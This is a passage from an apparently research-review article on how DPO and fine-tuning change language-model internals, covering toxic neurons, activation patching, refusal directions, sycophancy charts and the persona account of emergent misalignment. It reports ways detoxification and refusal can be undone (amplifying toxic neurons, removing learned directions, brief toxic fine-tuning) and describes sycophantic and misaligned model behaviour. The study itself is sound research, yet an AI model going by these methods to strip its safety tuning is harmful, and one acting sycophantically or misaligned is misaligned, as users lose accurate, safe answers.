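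The one-step update given earlier, $\Delta v_i=-\eta\,a_i\,\delta$, predicts the same thing. On the same text, it changes the neuron's contribution by

$$a_i\,\Delta v_i = -\eta\,a_i^2\,\delta.$$

The square is never negative, so every neuron's contribution moves in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the sign of its activation. Each contribution is tiny when $a_i$ is near zero, but the contributions add up across the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

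Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the KL term in preference tuning keeps the changes small and spread out, but the DPO loss they give has no separate KL term. Their learning rate would explain the small size more simply. Training on 6,000 pairs in batches of four takes 1,500 steps. At 0.000001 per step, a weight would move only about 0.0015 even if every step moved it in the same direction.

They also reversed the effect by multiplying the input directions of just seven toxic neurons by 10. This raised the tuned model's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's, without worsening perplexity. The result is good evidence that the tuned model can still produce toxic text through these neurons, but weaker evidence that DPO worked by quieting them, because making toxic neurons fire ten times as strongly might raise toxicity in any model, tuned or not.

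A second team, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), confirmed the basic findings with the same pairs and prompts in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. DPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224 and left the toxic neurons' weights almost unchanged. Further fine-tuning on only ten toxic continuations raised the score to 0.357, reversing nearly half of the drop.

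### Patching activations

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the improvement comes from the toxic neurons firing less. The models were GPT-2 Medium and three larger base models, all trained on Lee and colleagues' pairs. They trained a new probe for each model and used a different toxicity classifier, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

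Their method was activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one model or run with its value from another to see what it causes. They ran the DPO model on the 1,199 test prompts, generated 20 tokens for each, and averaged each neuron's activation over all of them. Then they ran the original model with a chosen set of neurons held at those averages, and scored its continuations. If the set accounts for the whole effect, the score should fall to that of the DPO model. The share reproduced is

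$$\frac{\text{score of original}-\text{score after patching}}{\text{score of original}-\text{score after DPO}}.$$

The table gives toxicity scores. The rows for neuron groups and for the activation edit belong to experiments described below.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
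| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch one group (TP) | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Patch two groups (TP, AN) | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Patch three groups (TP, AN, TN) | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Activation edit | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

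Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter definition, which required a toxic word among a neuron's top ten tokens, left between 3 and 59 neurons per model, and patching those reproduced 0.4% to 20% of the effect. The fact that 256 neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger model can't fully explain the low shares, because Mistral and Llama have the same number of neurons and their shares still differ by a factor of five.

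The estimated share depends on the method. An earlier abstract from the project, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, switched off the toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. A later version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), estimated 4.9% by measuring how much less the neurons added along the probe's direction. By all of these estimates, most of the effect comes from other parts of the network.

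Using averages is a weakness of the patching method. A neuron that fires strongly on a few insults and hardly at all elsewhere has a low average, and holding it there removes its peaks even if DPO didn't. Patching in the original model's own averages would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from holding the neurons constant, but Yang and colleagues report no such control. The problem probably inflates the share of the drop attributed to toxic neurons, so the finding that they explain only a small part of it is fairly safe.

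### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction. Up to a constant factor, this is

$$c_i = \bar a_i\,(v_i\cdot w_{\mathrm{tox}}),$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation. The output directions again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, so nearly all of the change in $c_i$ came from the activations. They shifted by 0.66% on average in Llama and 16.7% in Mistral. In each model, $c_i$ fell for 52% to 58% of the neurons and rose for the rest. DPO's effect on toxicity is therefore the small difference between two large and opposing sums.

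The neurons whose $c_i$ fell form four groups, by whether a neuron's output direction points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and whether its activation was positive (P) or negative (N) before DPO. The invented numbers below show how each group can contribute, with $v_i\cdot w_{\mathrm{tox}}$ equal to 0.5 or −0.5.

| Group | $v_i\cdot w_{\mathrm{tox}}$ | Activation | $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
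| TP | 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| TN | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| AP | −0.5 | 0.40 → 0.44 | −0.20 → −0.22 |
| AN | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Lee and colleagues' account covers only the TP neurons. AN neurons have output directions that point away from toxicity, but their negative activations reverse those directions, so they add a little toxicity. DPO reduces this effect by bringing their activations closer to zero. In GPT-2 Medium, where 87% of all neurons have negative average activations, AN neurons made up 51% of the neurons whose $c_i$ fell, and TP neurons only 7%. In Llama, each group made up about a quarter.

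Two signs allow only four combinations, so any neuron whose $c_i$ fell must belong to one of these groups. Finding the same four groups in every model is therefore little evidence about DPO. The patching results are more informative. Patching all four groups reproduced 121% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

Yang and colleagues suggest that patching can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved the wrong way. But if the patch keeps every helpful shift and drops every harmful one, it should reduce toxicity more than DPO in all four models. It reduces toxicity less than DPO in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that some of DPO's effect there comes from attention, from activations that depend on context in ways an average can't capture, or from kinds of toxicity that the probe misses. Patching all MLP neurons at once, helpful and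 harmful, would imitate DPO most closely, but the paper doesn't report this.

Patching the harmful half on its own raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium and to between 0.536 and 0.686 in the others. This answers part of the worry about averages, since keeping half of the neurons fixed doesn't by itself lower toxicity. The direction of the shifts matters, and the probe identifies it well enough to predict whether patching will raise or lower toxicity.

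Patching all four groups left Llama's log perplexity at 1.94 and changed the other models' by no more than 0.03. This result is hard to believe as it stands, because the patch holds more than half of a model's MLP neurons constant, which ought to damage its predictions badly. The paper calls the impact minimal but doesn't explain why.

It is also doubtful that DPO coordinates these groups. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in every model, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the shifts are largely random. But a correlation over hundreds of thousands of neurons can hide a pattern in a few of them. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues plotted the size of the shifts against alignment, the neurons pointing most strongly towards or away from toxicity had changed the most. So DPO does change the toxic neurons more than most, even if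 they account for little of the total effect.

The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues tried three directions, corresponding roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the neurons pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these and away from it on another, so they no longer fitted into a single group.

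### An edit that imitates DPO

If many small shifts along one direction are enough to reduce toxicity, it should be possible to make them by hand. Yang and colleagues tested this with an edit that uses only the probe and the original model. For the selected neurons, it changes the activation by a fraction $\alpha$ of its own size:

$$a_i \;\leftarrow\; a_i - \alpha\,|a_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i\cdot w_{\mathrm{tox}}).$$

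This lowers $c_i$ for every edited neuron. The best compromise used $\alpha=1\%$ on 55% of the neurons in each group, ranked by cosine similarity with the probe. In the first table, the edited models are less toxic than the DPO models in three cases and equally toxic for Llama. The side effects on perplexity and F1 differed, though. The perplexities here are converted from the paper's log values, and F1 measures word overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones.

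| | Perplexity: original | DPO | Edit | F1: original | DPO | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 | 23 | 22 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 172 | 96 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

DPO doubled Llama's perplexity, which is easy to miss on the log scale, while the edit barely changed it. The edit reduced F1 more than DPO did, by 5% to 13% of the original score compared with at most 2%. Editing 80% of the neurons instead of 55% lowered Mistral's toxicity score to 0.038, but its F1 fell further, to 0.179. A toxicity classifier can give bland or broken text a low score, so a score this low isn't necessarily an improvement.

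The edit's 1% change can do as much as DPO because it avoids most of the cancellation between neurons that occurs under DPO. Suppose 100,000 neurons all shift their $c_i$ by the same amount, 53,000 of them down and 47,000 up. The net effect is the same as shifting 6,000 neurons down. If 55,000 shift down and none shift up, each shift can be about one-ninth the size for the same result. Real shifts vary in size, so this example is a simplification.

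The edit doesn't need labelled comments. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". With 60% of the neurons edited, this version beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral and came close in the other two models. Editing 80% lowered toxicity further in three of the models but raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 5.82, making it much worse at predicting ordinary text.

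Yang and colleagues present the edit as an alternative that needs no weight updates, but it could also be stored in the weights if each neuron's group is fixed in advance from its average activation. The edit then just multiplies the neuron's output by 0.99 or 1.01, which is equivalent to rescaling $v_i$. The weight delta would have less than 1% of the norm of the output matrices it changes, and each $v_i$ would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with its old value. We can therefore infer very little from the near-perfect cosines after DPO about how much the model's behaviour can change.

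The edit also shows that the original model contains a direction along which small changes reduce toxicity. DPO may still use a different mechanism, since two different interventions can lower the same score.

### Is it one steering vector?

Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer, with no neuron-level work at all, achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in the four models. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, go further and describe DPO itself as adding a steering vector, a fixed direction $d$, to the activations:

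$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x)\approx h_0(x)+\alpha\,d.$$

The argument starts from a single choice between two tokens. In that case, DPO moves the final hidden state along $u_w-u_l$, the difference between the tokens' unembedding rows, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that this direction depends on the pair of tokens. So using a single $d$ for all texts requires a further local approximation. For longer responses, the two-token argument is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ.

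To test how easily an attacker could undo detoxification, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues computed the average difference at each layer between the original and tuned models' activations on toxic text. They then removed that direction from the tuned model's activations as it ran. If DPO mostly added one vector per layer, this should have undone most of its effect. It undid about 31% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in Gemma 2B. Removing a direction doesn't perfectly reverse DPO, because it also deletes whatever the original model had along that direction, but the Gemma result is hard to reconcile with a single vector per layer.

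Toxicity is also unusually easy to capture with a single direction. The rejected continuations contain many swear words and insults, whose unembedding rows are probably similar, so $u_w-u_l$ should point in a similar direction for many pairs. A preference for sound reasoning or honest answers has no comparable set of words to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. These experiments cover one behaviour in models of at most 8 billion weights, trained from base checkpoints on synthetic pairs, so they don't show whether DPO works the same way for other behaviours.

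## Comparing internals: is the old machinery rewritten or used differently?

When a model stops showing a behaviour, training may have destroyed the machinery behind it or only made the model use that machinery less often. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from outputs alone, so they compare activations before and after training, and intervene on both models to see what each still responds to.

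### What a change in behaviour could be inside

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, describe a behaviour with a small local model:

$$p(\text{behaviour}\mid x) \approx \sigma(\beta\cdot z + \tau), \qquad z = U^\top h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is a vector of activations, and the columns of $U$ are the few directions that carry the behaviour. The coordinates $z$ are the text's position along those directions, $\beta$ is how strongly each direction affects the output, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Training can change any of these.

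Suppose there is one direction, with $\beta=2$, $\tau=-1$ and $z=1.5$, so the behaviour has a probability of 0.88. The probability falls to 0.5 if $z$ drops to 0.5, $\beta$ drops to 0.67 or $\tau$ drops to −3. Adding 1 to $z$ afterwards restores the probability to 0.88 if $z$ or $\tau$ had dropped, so one has to measure $z$ itself to tell these two cases apart. If $\beta$ had dropped, the probability rises only to 0.66.

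| Change inside the model | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Training removed a mechanism | No push on the activations brings the behaviour back, and relearning it takes as long as learning it did |
| Training built a new mechanism | Disabling some component stops the behaviour in the tuned model, but the same component has no such role in the base model |
| The representation moved | A probe trained on the base model fails on the tuned model, but a fresh probe works |
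| The model enters the old states less often | The old probe still works, activations along it are lower on ordinary prompts, and raising them restores the behaviour |
| The old states affect the output less | Activations are as before, but the same push changes the output less |

Several of these can happen at once, for example if a new mechanism suppresses an old one that is still intact. Removal is the hardest to establish, because researchers who fail to find a mechanism may have looked in the wrong place. In the toxicity experiments, the toxic neurons kept their weights but fired less, which fits the fourth row. However, these neurons accounted for only a small part of the effect.

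In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied how further training changes small transformers on synthetic tasks, such as counting a symbol in a string. The training rarely removed an old capability. It usually added what they called a wrapper, a small change that hid the capability. A little training on a related task quickly restored the capability. These experiments used supervised training on toy problems, so they show what can happen, but other evidence is needed to show that it happens in large models.

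### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions on four properties. For Llama 3.1 8B, it uses Meta's base and Instruct models and the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. The Instruct model and the SFT checkpoint were trained separately from the same base, although the paper describes the SFT model as an intermediate stage. Differences between the two therefore don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

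To locate factual knowledge, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced the activation at one layer and one token position with its value from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The subject, the object and the last token were the positions that mattered. The resulting maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. However, they set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlation does not reflect differences among weaker locations. Some individual positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

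Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into the other. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. The results support the claim that old representations are kept fairly directly, since the post-trained model's later layers could still use the base activations. It is less certain that new ones are added, because a patched activation carries everything the model represents at that position, and any unfamiliar part of it could disrupt the base model.

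Fine-tuning most clearly preserves the truth direction, which is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the Instruct model's activations about as well as one built from the Instruct model's own direction. Across six datasets, it ranged from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as effectively as using the Instruct model's own direction.

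The results for refusal were more complicated. A refusal direction was extracted in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. It was then removed from the activations on harmful prompts or added to the activations on harmless ones, and the effect was measured by counting answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model | Direction from | Refusals of harmful prompts, direction removed | Refusals of harmless prompts, direction added |
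|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | none | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had a low cosine similarity with the other two and barely affected the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, which seems unlikely if that direction were unrelated to refusal in the SFT model. The base model also refuses only about a fifth of harmful prompts, so the direction extracted from it may mostly reflect a prompt's topic and only weakly reflect refusal.

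The SFT direction worked well in the Instruct model, even though different developers trained the two models on different data. This would be unlikely if each run had built refusal from nothing. Du and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which refusal directions from Instruct models worked in base models. The table does show some change, but I think "strengthened and partly moved" fits these results better than "newly built".

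The fourth property was confidence, which often differs between base and post-trained models. Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which are last-layer neurons with large weights that hardly favour any token over another. These neurons act through layer normalisation to make the whole distribution sharper or flatter. Mostly the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after post-training, and their weights were similar, so Du and colleagues infer that entropy neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. The weights alone don't support this inference, because the toxic neurons also kept their weights but fired less. Testing it would also require comparing how strongly the entropy neurons fire in the two models.

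### Repetition and sycophancy in 23 models

Wang and colleagues make the broadest claim about rewriting and reuse. They studied two behaviours with little in common: repetition, in which a model falls into a loop, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's mistaken claim. The 23 models they tested came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 70 billion weights.

For each model, they averaged the activation of every MLP neuron over the part of a text that shows the behaviour. They then trained a sparse classifier, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights. This left 20 to 61 neurons per model for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, 26 and 92 of the 458,752 MLP neurons remained. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these neurons vary most, and made the leading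 directions the columns of $U$. The paper calls this set of directions the behaviour's chart. A second version of each chart uses the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output instead of its activation.

The repetition charts have some causal effect. Amplifying the activations along them made all 23 models more repetitive, by an average of 12 percentage points between the lowest and highest settings. However, the repetitive and non-repetitive examples came from different sets of prompts, so the classifier may also have picked up some differences between the prompts.

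Wang and colleagues compared sycophancy charts across models using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of two models' coordinates that rise and fall together on the same examples. The average correlation between activation charts was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for randomly chosen neurons. The average was 0.75 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so much of the structure survives post-training.

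For repetition, Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly a push along the chart changed the behaviour. In seven of ten public pairs, the instruction-tuned model responded more strongly than its base model. This counts against the idea that post-training generally works by weakening the old states' effect on the output. But public pairs mix several training methods, so they ran their own training.

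### SFT and DPO from the same base model

They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more of each behaviour ("up") or less of it ("down"), using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They then compared each tuned model's chart $U_b$ with the base model's chart $U_a$. If both have $r$ directions, the overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2,$$

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions, once they are matched as closely as possible. Identical charts have an overlap of 1, and charts at right angles have an overlap of 0. For example, two planes that share one line and are otherwise 60° apart have an overlap of $(1+0.25)/2$, or 0.625.

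In the table, "retention" is how well the base chart separates positive from negative examples in the tuned model, relative to the tuned model's own chart. "Probability" is the probability the model assigns to text that shows the behaviour. For repetition, "score" is the share of three-character sequences that are repeated. For sycophancy, it is a preference for sycophantic answers.

| Behaviour | Training | Overlap | Mean angle | Retention | Probability | Score |
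|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, up | SFT | 0.69 | 27.8° | 0.94 | 0.968 | 0.723 |
| | DPO | 0.96 | 3.6° | 1.10 | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 36.1° | 0.90 | 0.967 | 0.942 |
| Repetition, down | SFT | 0.71 | 25.8° | 0.94 | 0.920 | 0.372 |
| | DPO | 0.92 | 7.2° | 1.05 | 0.885 | 0.434 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 35.2° | 0.70 | 0.596 | 0.565 |
| Sycophancy, up | SFT | 0.77 | 24.7° | 0.97 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
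| | DPO | 0.94 | 10.1° | 1.00 | 0.370 | 0.474 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.72 | 29.0° | 0.88 | 0.851 | 0.666 |
| Sycophancy, down | SFT | 0.80 | 22.0° | 0.81 | 0.442 | 0.330 |
| | DPO | 0.94 | 9.7° | 0.99 | 0.342 | 0.436 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 0.70 | 30.9° | 0.82 | 0.389 | 0.297 |

The average overlap with the base chart was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly reweights what is already there. All of their "reward optimisation" runs used DPO, so the result doesn't cover RLVR or RLHF with a reward model.

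### Does the comparison hold up?

The DPO runs barely changed the behaviour. After six steps, both sycophancy runs gave sycophantic text a probability of 0.355. By step 60, the "up" run had reached 0.370 and the "down" run 0.342, whereas SFT reached 0.886. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat itself scored slightly lower than the one trained not to. With so little change in behaviour, the internals would be expected to change little too.

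The early checkpoints suggest that DPO moved the chart even less than the table implies. At step 6, the two sycophancy runs had the same overlap with the base, 0.9498, and the same mean angle, although they were training in opposite directions. This is most likely because training had barely changed the model by then. If so, this procedure gives an overlap of about 0.95 even for an unchanged model, and the final overlap of 0.94 is almost indistinguishable from no change.

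Wang and colleagues also compare the runs at equal fractions of training, even though the number of steps differs, and they do not control for the size of the weight delta. In the runs described earlier, DPO deltas were often more than ten times smaller than SFT deltas. A fairer test would compare DPO with an early SFT checkpoint that had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

DPO after SFT is more informative because it changed the models substantially. In the "up" run for sycophancy, the perplexity of truthful answers rose from 12 after SFT to 1,485 after DPO, while the overlap with the base fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. This supports the claim that DPO can change outputs a lot without moving the chart much. In the "down" run for repetition, the probability of repetitive text fell from 0.920 to 0.596, and the overlap fell from 0.71 to 0.60, a larger drop than when DPO started from the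 base model. These overlaps are measured against the base chart, so they don't directly show how far DPO moved the model from its SFT starting point.

The overlap for repetition is also hard to interpret, because a low value may mostly mean that the classifier picked different neurons the second time. Sparse classifiers often swap one neuron for another that carries much the same information, even when the underlying representation is stable. The published distances imply charts with 22 to 25 directions, but the base chart was built from only 26 neurons. It therefore spans nearly the whole space defined by those neurons and can't rotate far without bringing in others. The DPO figures fit this reading closely. If 23 of 25 directions stayed the same and two became perpendicular to the base chart, the overlap would be 0.92 and the mean angle 7.2°, exactly as reported for the "down" run.

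"Rewrites" is a strong word for the SFT results. The sycophancy charts have 28 or 29 directions among 92 neurons. Two random charts of that size would overlap by about 0.3, but the charts from before and after SFT overlap by about 0.8. Under the paper's criterion, a behaviour has moved to a new chart only when retention is far below 1. Retention after SFT alone was between 0.81 and 0.97, so the base chart still separated the examples nearly as well as the new one.

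The best sign of real movement after SFT comes from tracing four pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers token by token through the base chart. After SFT towards sycophancy, the paths left the region that the base model used, even as the preference for the sycophantic answer grew. After DPO, the paths mostly stayed inside that region, but the DPO model had also changed much less. Four examples from one model are too few to support a general claim.

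The evidence for "reweights" is weaker still. Wang and colleagues measured how far the activations extended along the chart and how strongly the output responded to it, and report that DPO usually changed both only modestly. They accept that their results support preservation more directly than reweighting. Brief DPO left the chart nearly intact in these runs, but how a longer run would change the behaviour remains an open question.

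### A single layer in a single pair of models

Another way to look for the change is by layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, took 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. He ran them through Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version, replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those of the tuned model, and measured the change in

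$$\Delta = \log p(\text{preferred}\mid x) - \log p(\text{rejected}\mid x).$$

The largest increases came from the middle layers. At layer 9, keeping only the four strongest components of the tuned activations gave an average effect of 161.6, almost the same as the 160.3 from using all of them. Chaudhury also fitted a sparse regression that predicted the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 of layers 0 to 15 kept a nonzero coefficient. He concludes that preference tuning acts through a small part of the middle of the network.

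But that coefficient was −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably also strongly correlated, since each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a sparse regression on 80 examples may keep one layer over another almost arbitrarily.

The patching result is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at a layer, everything after that layer depends on it, so patching the last layer should nearly reproduce the tuned model's predictions. A much larger effect from patching a middle layer would mean that the patched model favours the preferred responses more than the tuned model does. That could happen simply because the base model's later layers handle the tuned activations badly, as they often did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

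The study doesn't isolate preference tuning either. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning in the text but labels it DPO in a figure. Chaudhury also acknowledges that one pair of models and part of one dataset can't establish a general rule. In the toxicity experiments, where the training method is known, small changes in many layers produced the effect.

### Selecting a character

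*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the broadest account of reuse. It argues that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting human text requires predicting many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the post-trained model behaves. In terms of the five possible changes, the model on this account mostly enters states it already had, but enters some of them much more often.

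The strictest version treats fine-tuning as conditioning on evidence. With $c$ ranging over characters, a model's predictions are then

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c),$$

and training changes only the weight $p(c\mid x)$ of each character. Suppose a model begins with a weight of 90% on a competent assistant, 8% on a careless one and 2% on a malicious one. They would write insecure code for an ordinary request with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 50%. After one such example, Bayes' rule gives weights of 21%, 56% and 23%. The malicious character has become about twelve times as likely, and it would also give bad advice on other subjects. That is how the account explains emergent misalignment.

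It also explains a remedy called inoculation prompting. If the prompt is an explicit request for insecure code, all three characters would write it, so the example is little evidence of which one is answering. In the experiments that Marks and colleagues cite, training on the same code with such a prompt no longer produced broad misalignment. Another of their examples is a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

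Evidence from inside models addresses this question more directly. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model even if they were trained on its base model. They also cite a 2025 study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. One feature became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Turning it up increased the misaligned behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It was also present in the base models, where it marked helpful, professional people.

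These findings fit the fourth row of the table of possible changes well, where an old representation still works and the model uses it more often. They aren't specific to preference tuning, since emergent misalignment usually comes from supervised training on bad examples, and comparisons of finished assistants with base models combine the effects of every training stage.

Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that the account is complete. They think the strict conditioning version is too strong, and warn that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards reuse. They also cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

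One of their own experiments is hard to explain by a change in the Assistant character alone. The prompt described a user who would flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to favour and a harmful one. When continuing the user's text, the model assigned 88% probability to the result that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had thus changed the model's predictions about the user's coin flip, which fall outside the Assistant's own lines.

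Critics see reinforcement learning as the harder test of the persona account. Raters and reward models judge single responses, and the responses they favour may not add up to one coherent character. Strong optimisation can also make a model's written reasoning hard for people to follow, which doesn't look like the result of selecting any human author from the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to leave more room for behaviour that no persona explains, although they saw no clear decline in the account's usefulness during 2025.

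The account is also difficult to refute. When an assistant claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model simulating the character imperfectly. This may well be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any unhuman behaviour. Tests on internals are more precise. If post-training only selects among characters, the directions that control a new behaviour should already exist in the base model and have similar effects there. This holds for the truth direction but only partly for the refusal direction.

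## Editing the delta: adding, scaling, removing and replacing it

Comparing two models' internals shows where they differ. Editing the delta tests what the difference does. If a delta carries a behaviour, half of it should produce a weaker version of that behaviour, and its negative should produce the opposite. These edits give weights of the form

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta,$$

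where $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the starting model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Training had no reason to visit the other points on this line, so only an experiment can show how the model behaves there.

### What scaling should do

To first order, the edit changes the logits on text $x$ by $\alpha J(x)\Delta\theta$, in proportion to $\alpha$. The next-token distribution is then

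$$p_\alpha(w\mid x) \propto p_0(w\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,p_1(w\mid x)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.80 against a single alternative, so its odds went from 1 to 4. Adding half the delta to the starting model should give odds of 2, or a probability of 0.67. Adding twice the delta should give a probability of 0.94, and subtracting the delta should give 0.20.

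For preference tuning, scaling the delta has much the same effect as changing $\beta$. If responses are one token long, scaling by $\alpha$ turns the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the ideal optimum into $e^{\alpha r/\beta}$, which is the factor for $\beta/\alpha$. In the earlier example with three responses, doubling the delta would therefore have the same effect as halving $\beta$. For longer responses the match is only approximate, even if the logits are linear in the delta, because each token's distribution has its own normalising sum.

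The prediction fails once $\alpha$ is large enough in magnitude for the network's nonlinearities to matter. In the tea-and-coal miniature, fine-tuning raised a neuron's activation from 1 to 1.2. Scaling the delta by $\alpha$ makes the activation $1+0.2\alpha$, which reaches zero at $\alpha=-5$. The neuron switches off at that point, and subtracting more of the delta has no further effect on it.

Deltas in successive layers also multiply. If two successive layers each multiply a signal by 1, and fine-tuning raises both factors to 1.5, the layers together multiply the signal by 2.25.

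| $\alpha$ | Signal, linear prediction | Signal, actual |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

Subtracting the delta takes away 0.75, but adding it contributes 1.25. By $\alpha=-3$ the signal is growing again.

Rounding also limits how finely a small delta can be scaled. Suppose a DPO run moved a stored weight by a single bf16 step. If someone scales the delta by $\alpha$ and rounds the resulting weight to bf16, the weight returns to its old value at $\alpha=0.4$ and takes the full step at $\alpha=0.6$. Intermediate values require a finer format, such as fp32.

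### Task vectors and interference

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced the name task vector for a delta added or subtracted in this way. If $\tau_t$ is the delta from fine-tuning on task $t$, the sum $\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t$ can give a model for several tasks without further training, and subtracting a task vector can remove an ability, as Porrello and colleagues describe. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the delta from the original model. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. That delta came from supervised training to write toxic text, so the result doesn't show that subtracting a DPO delta would work as well.

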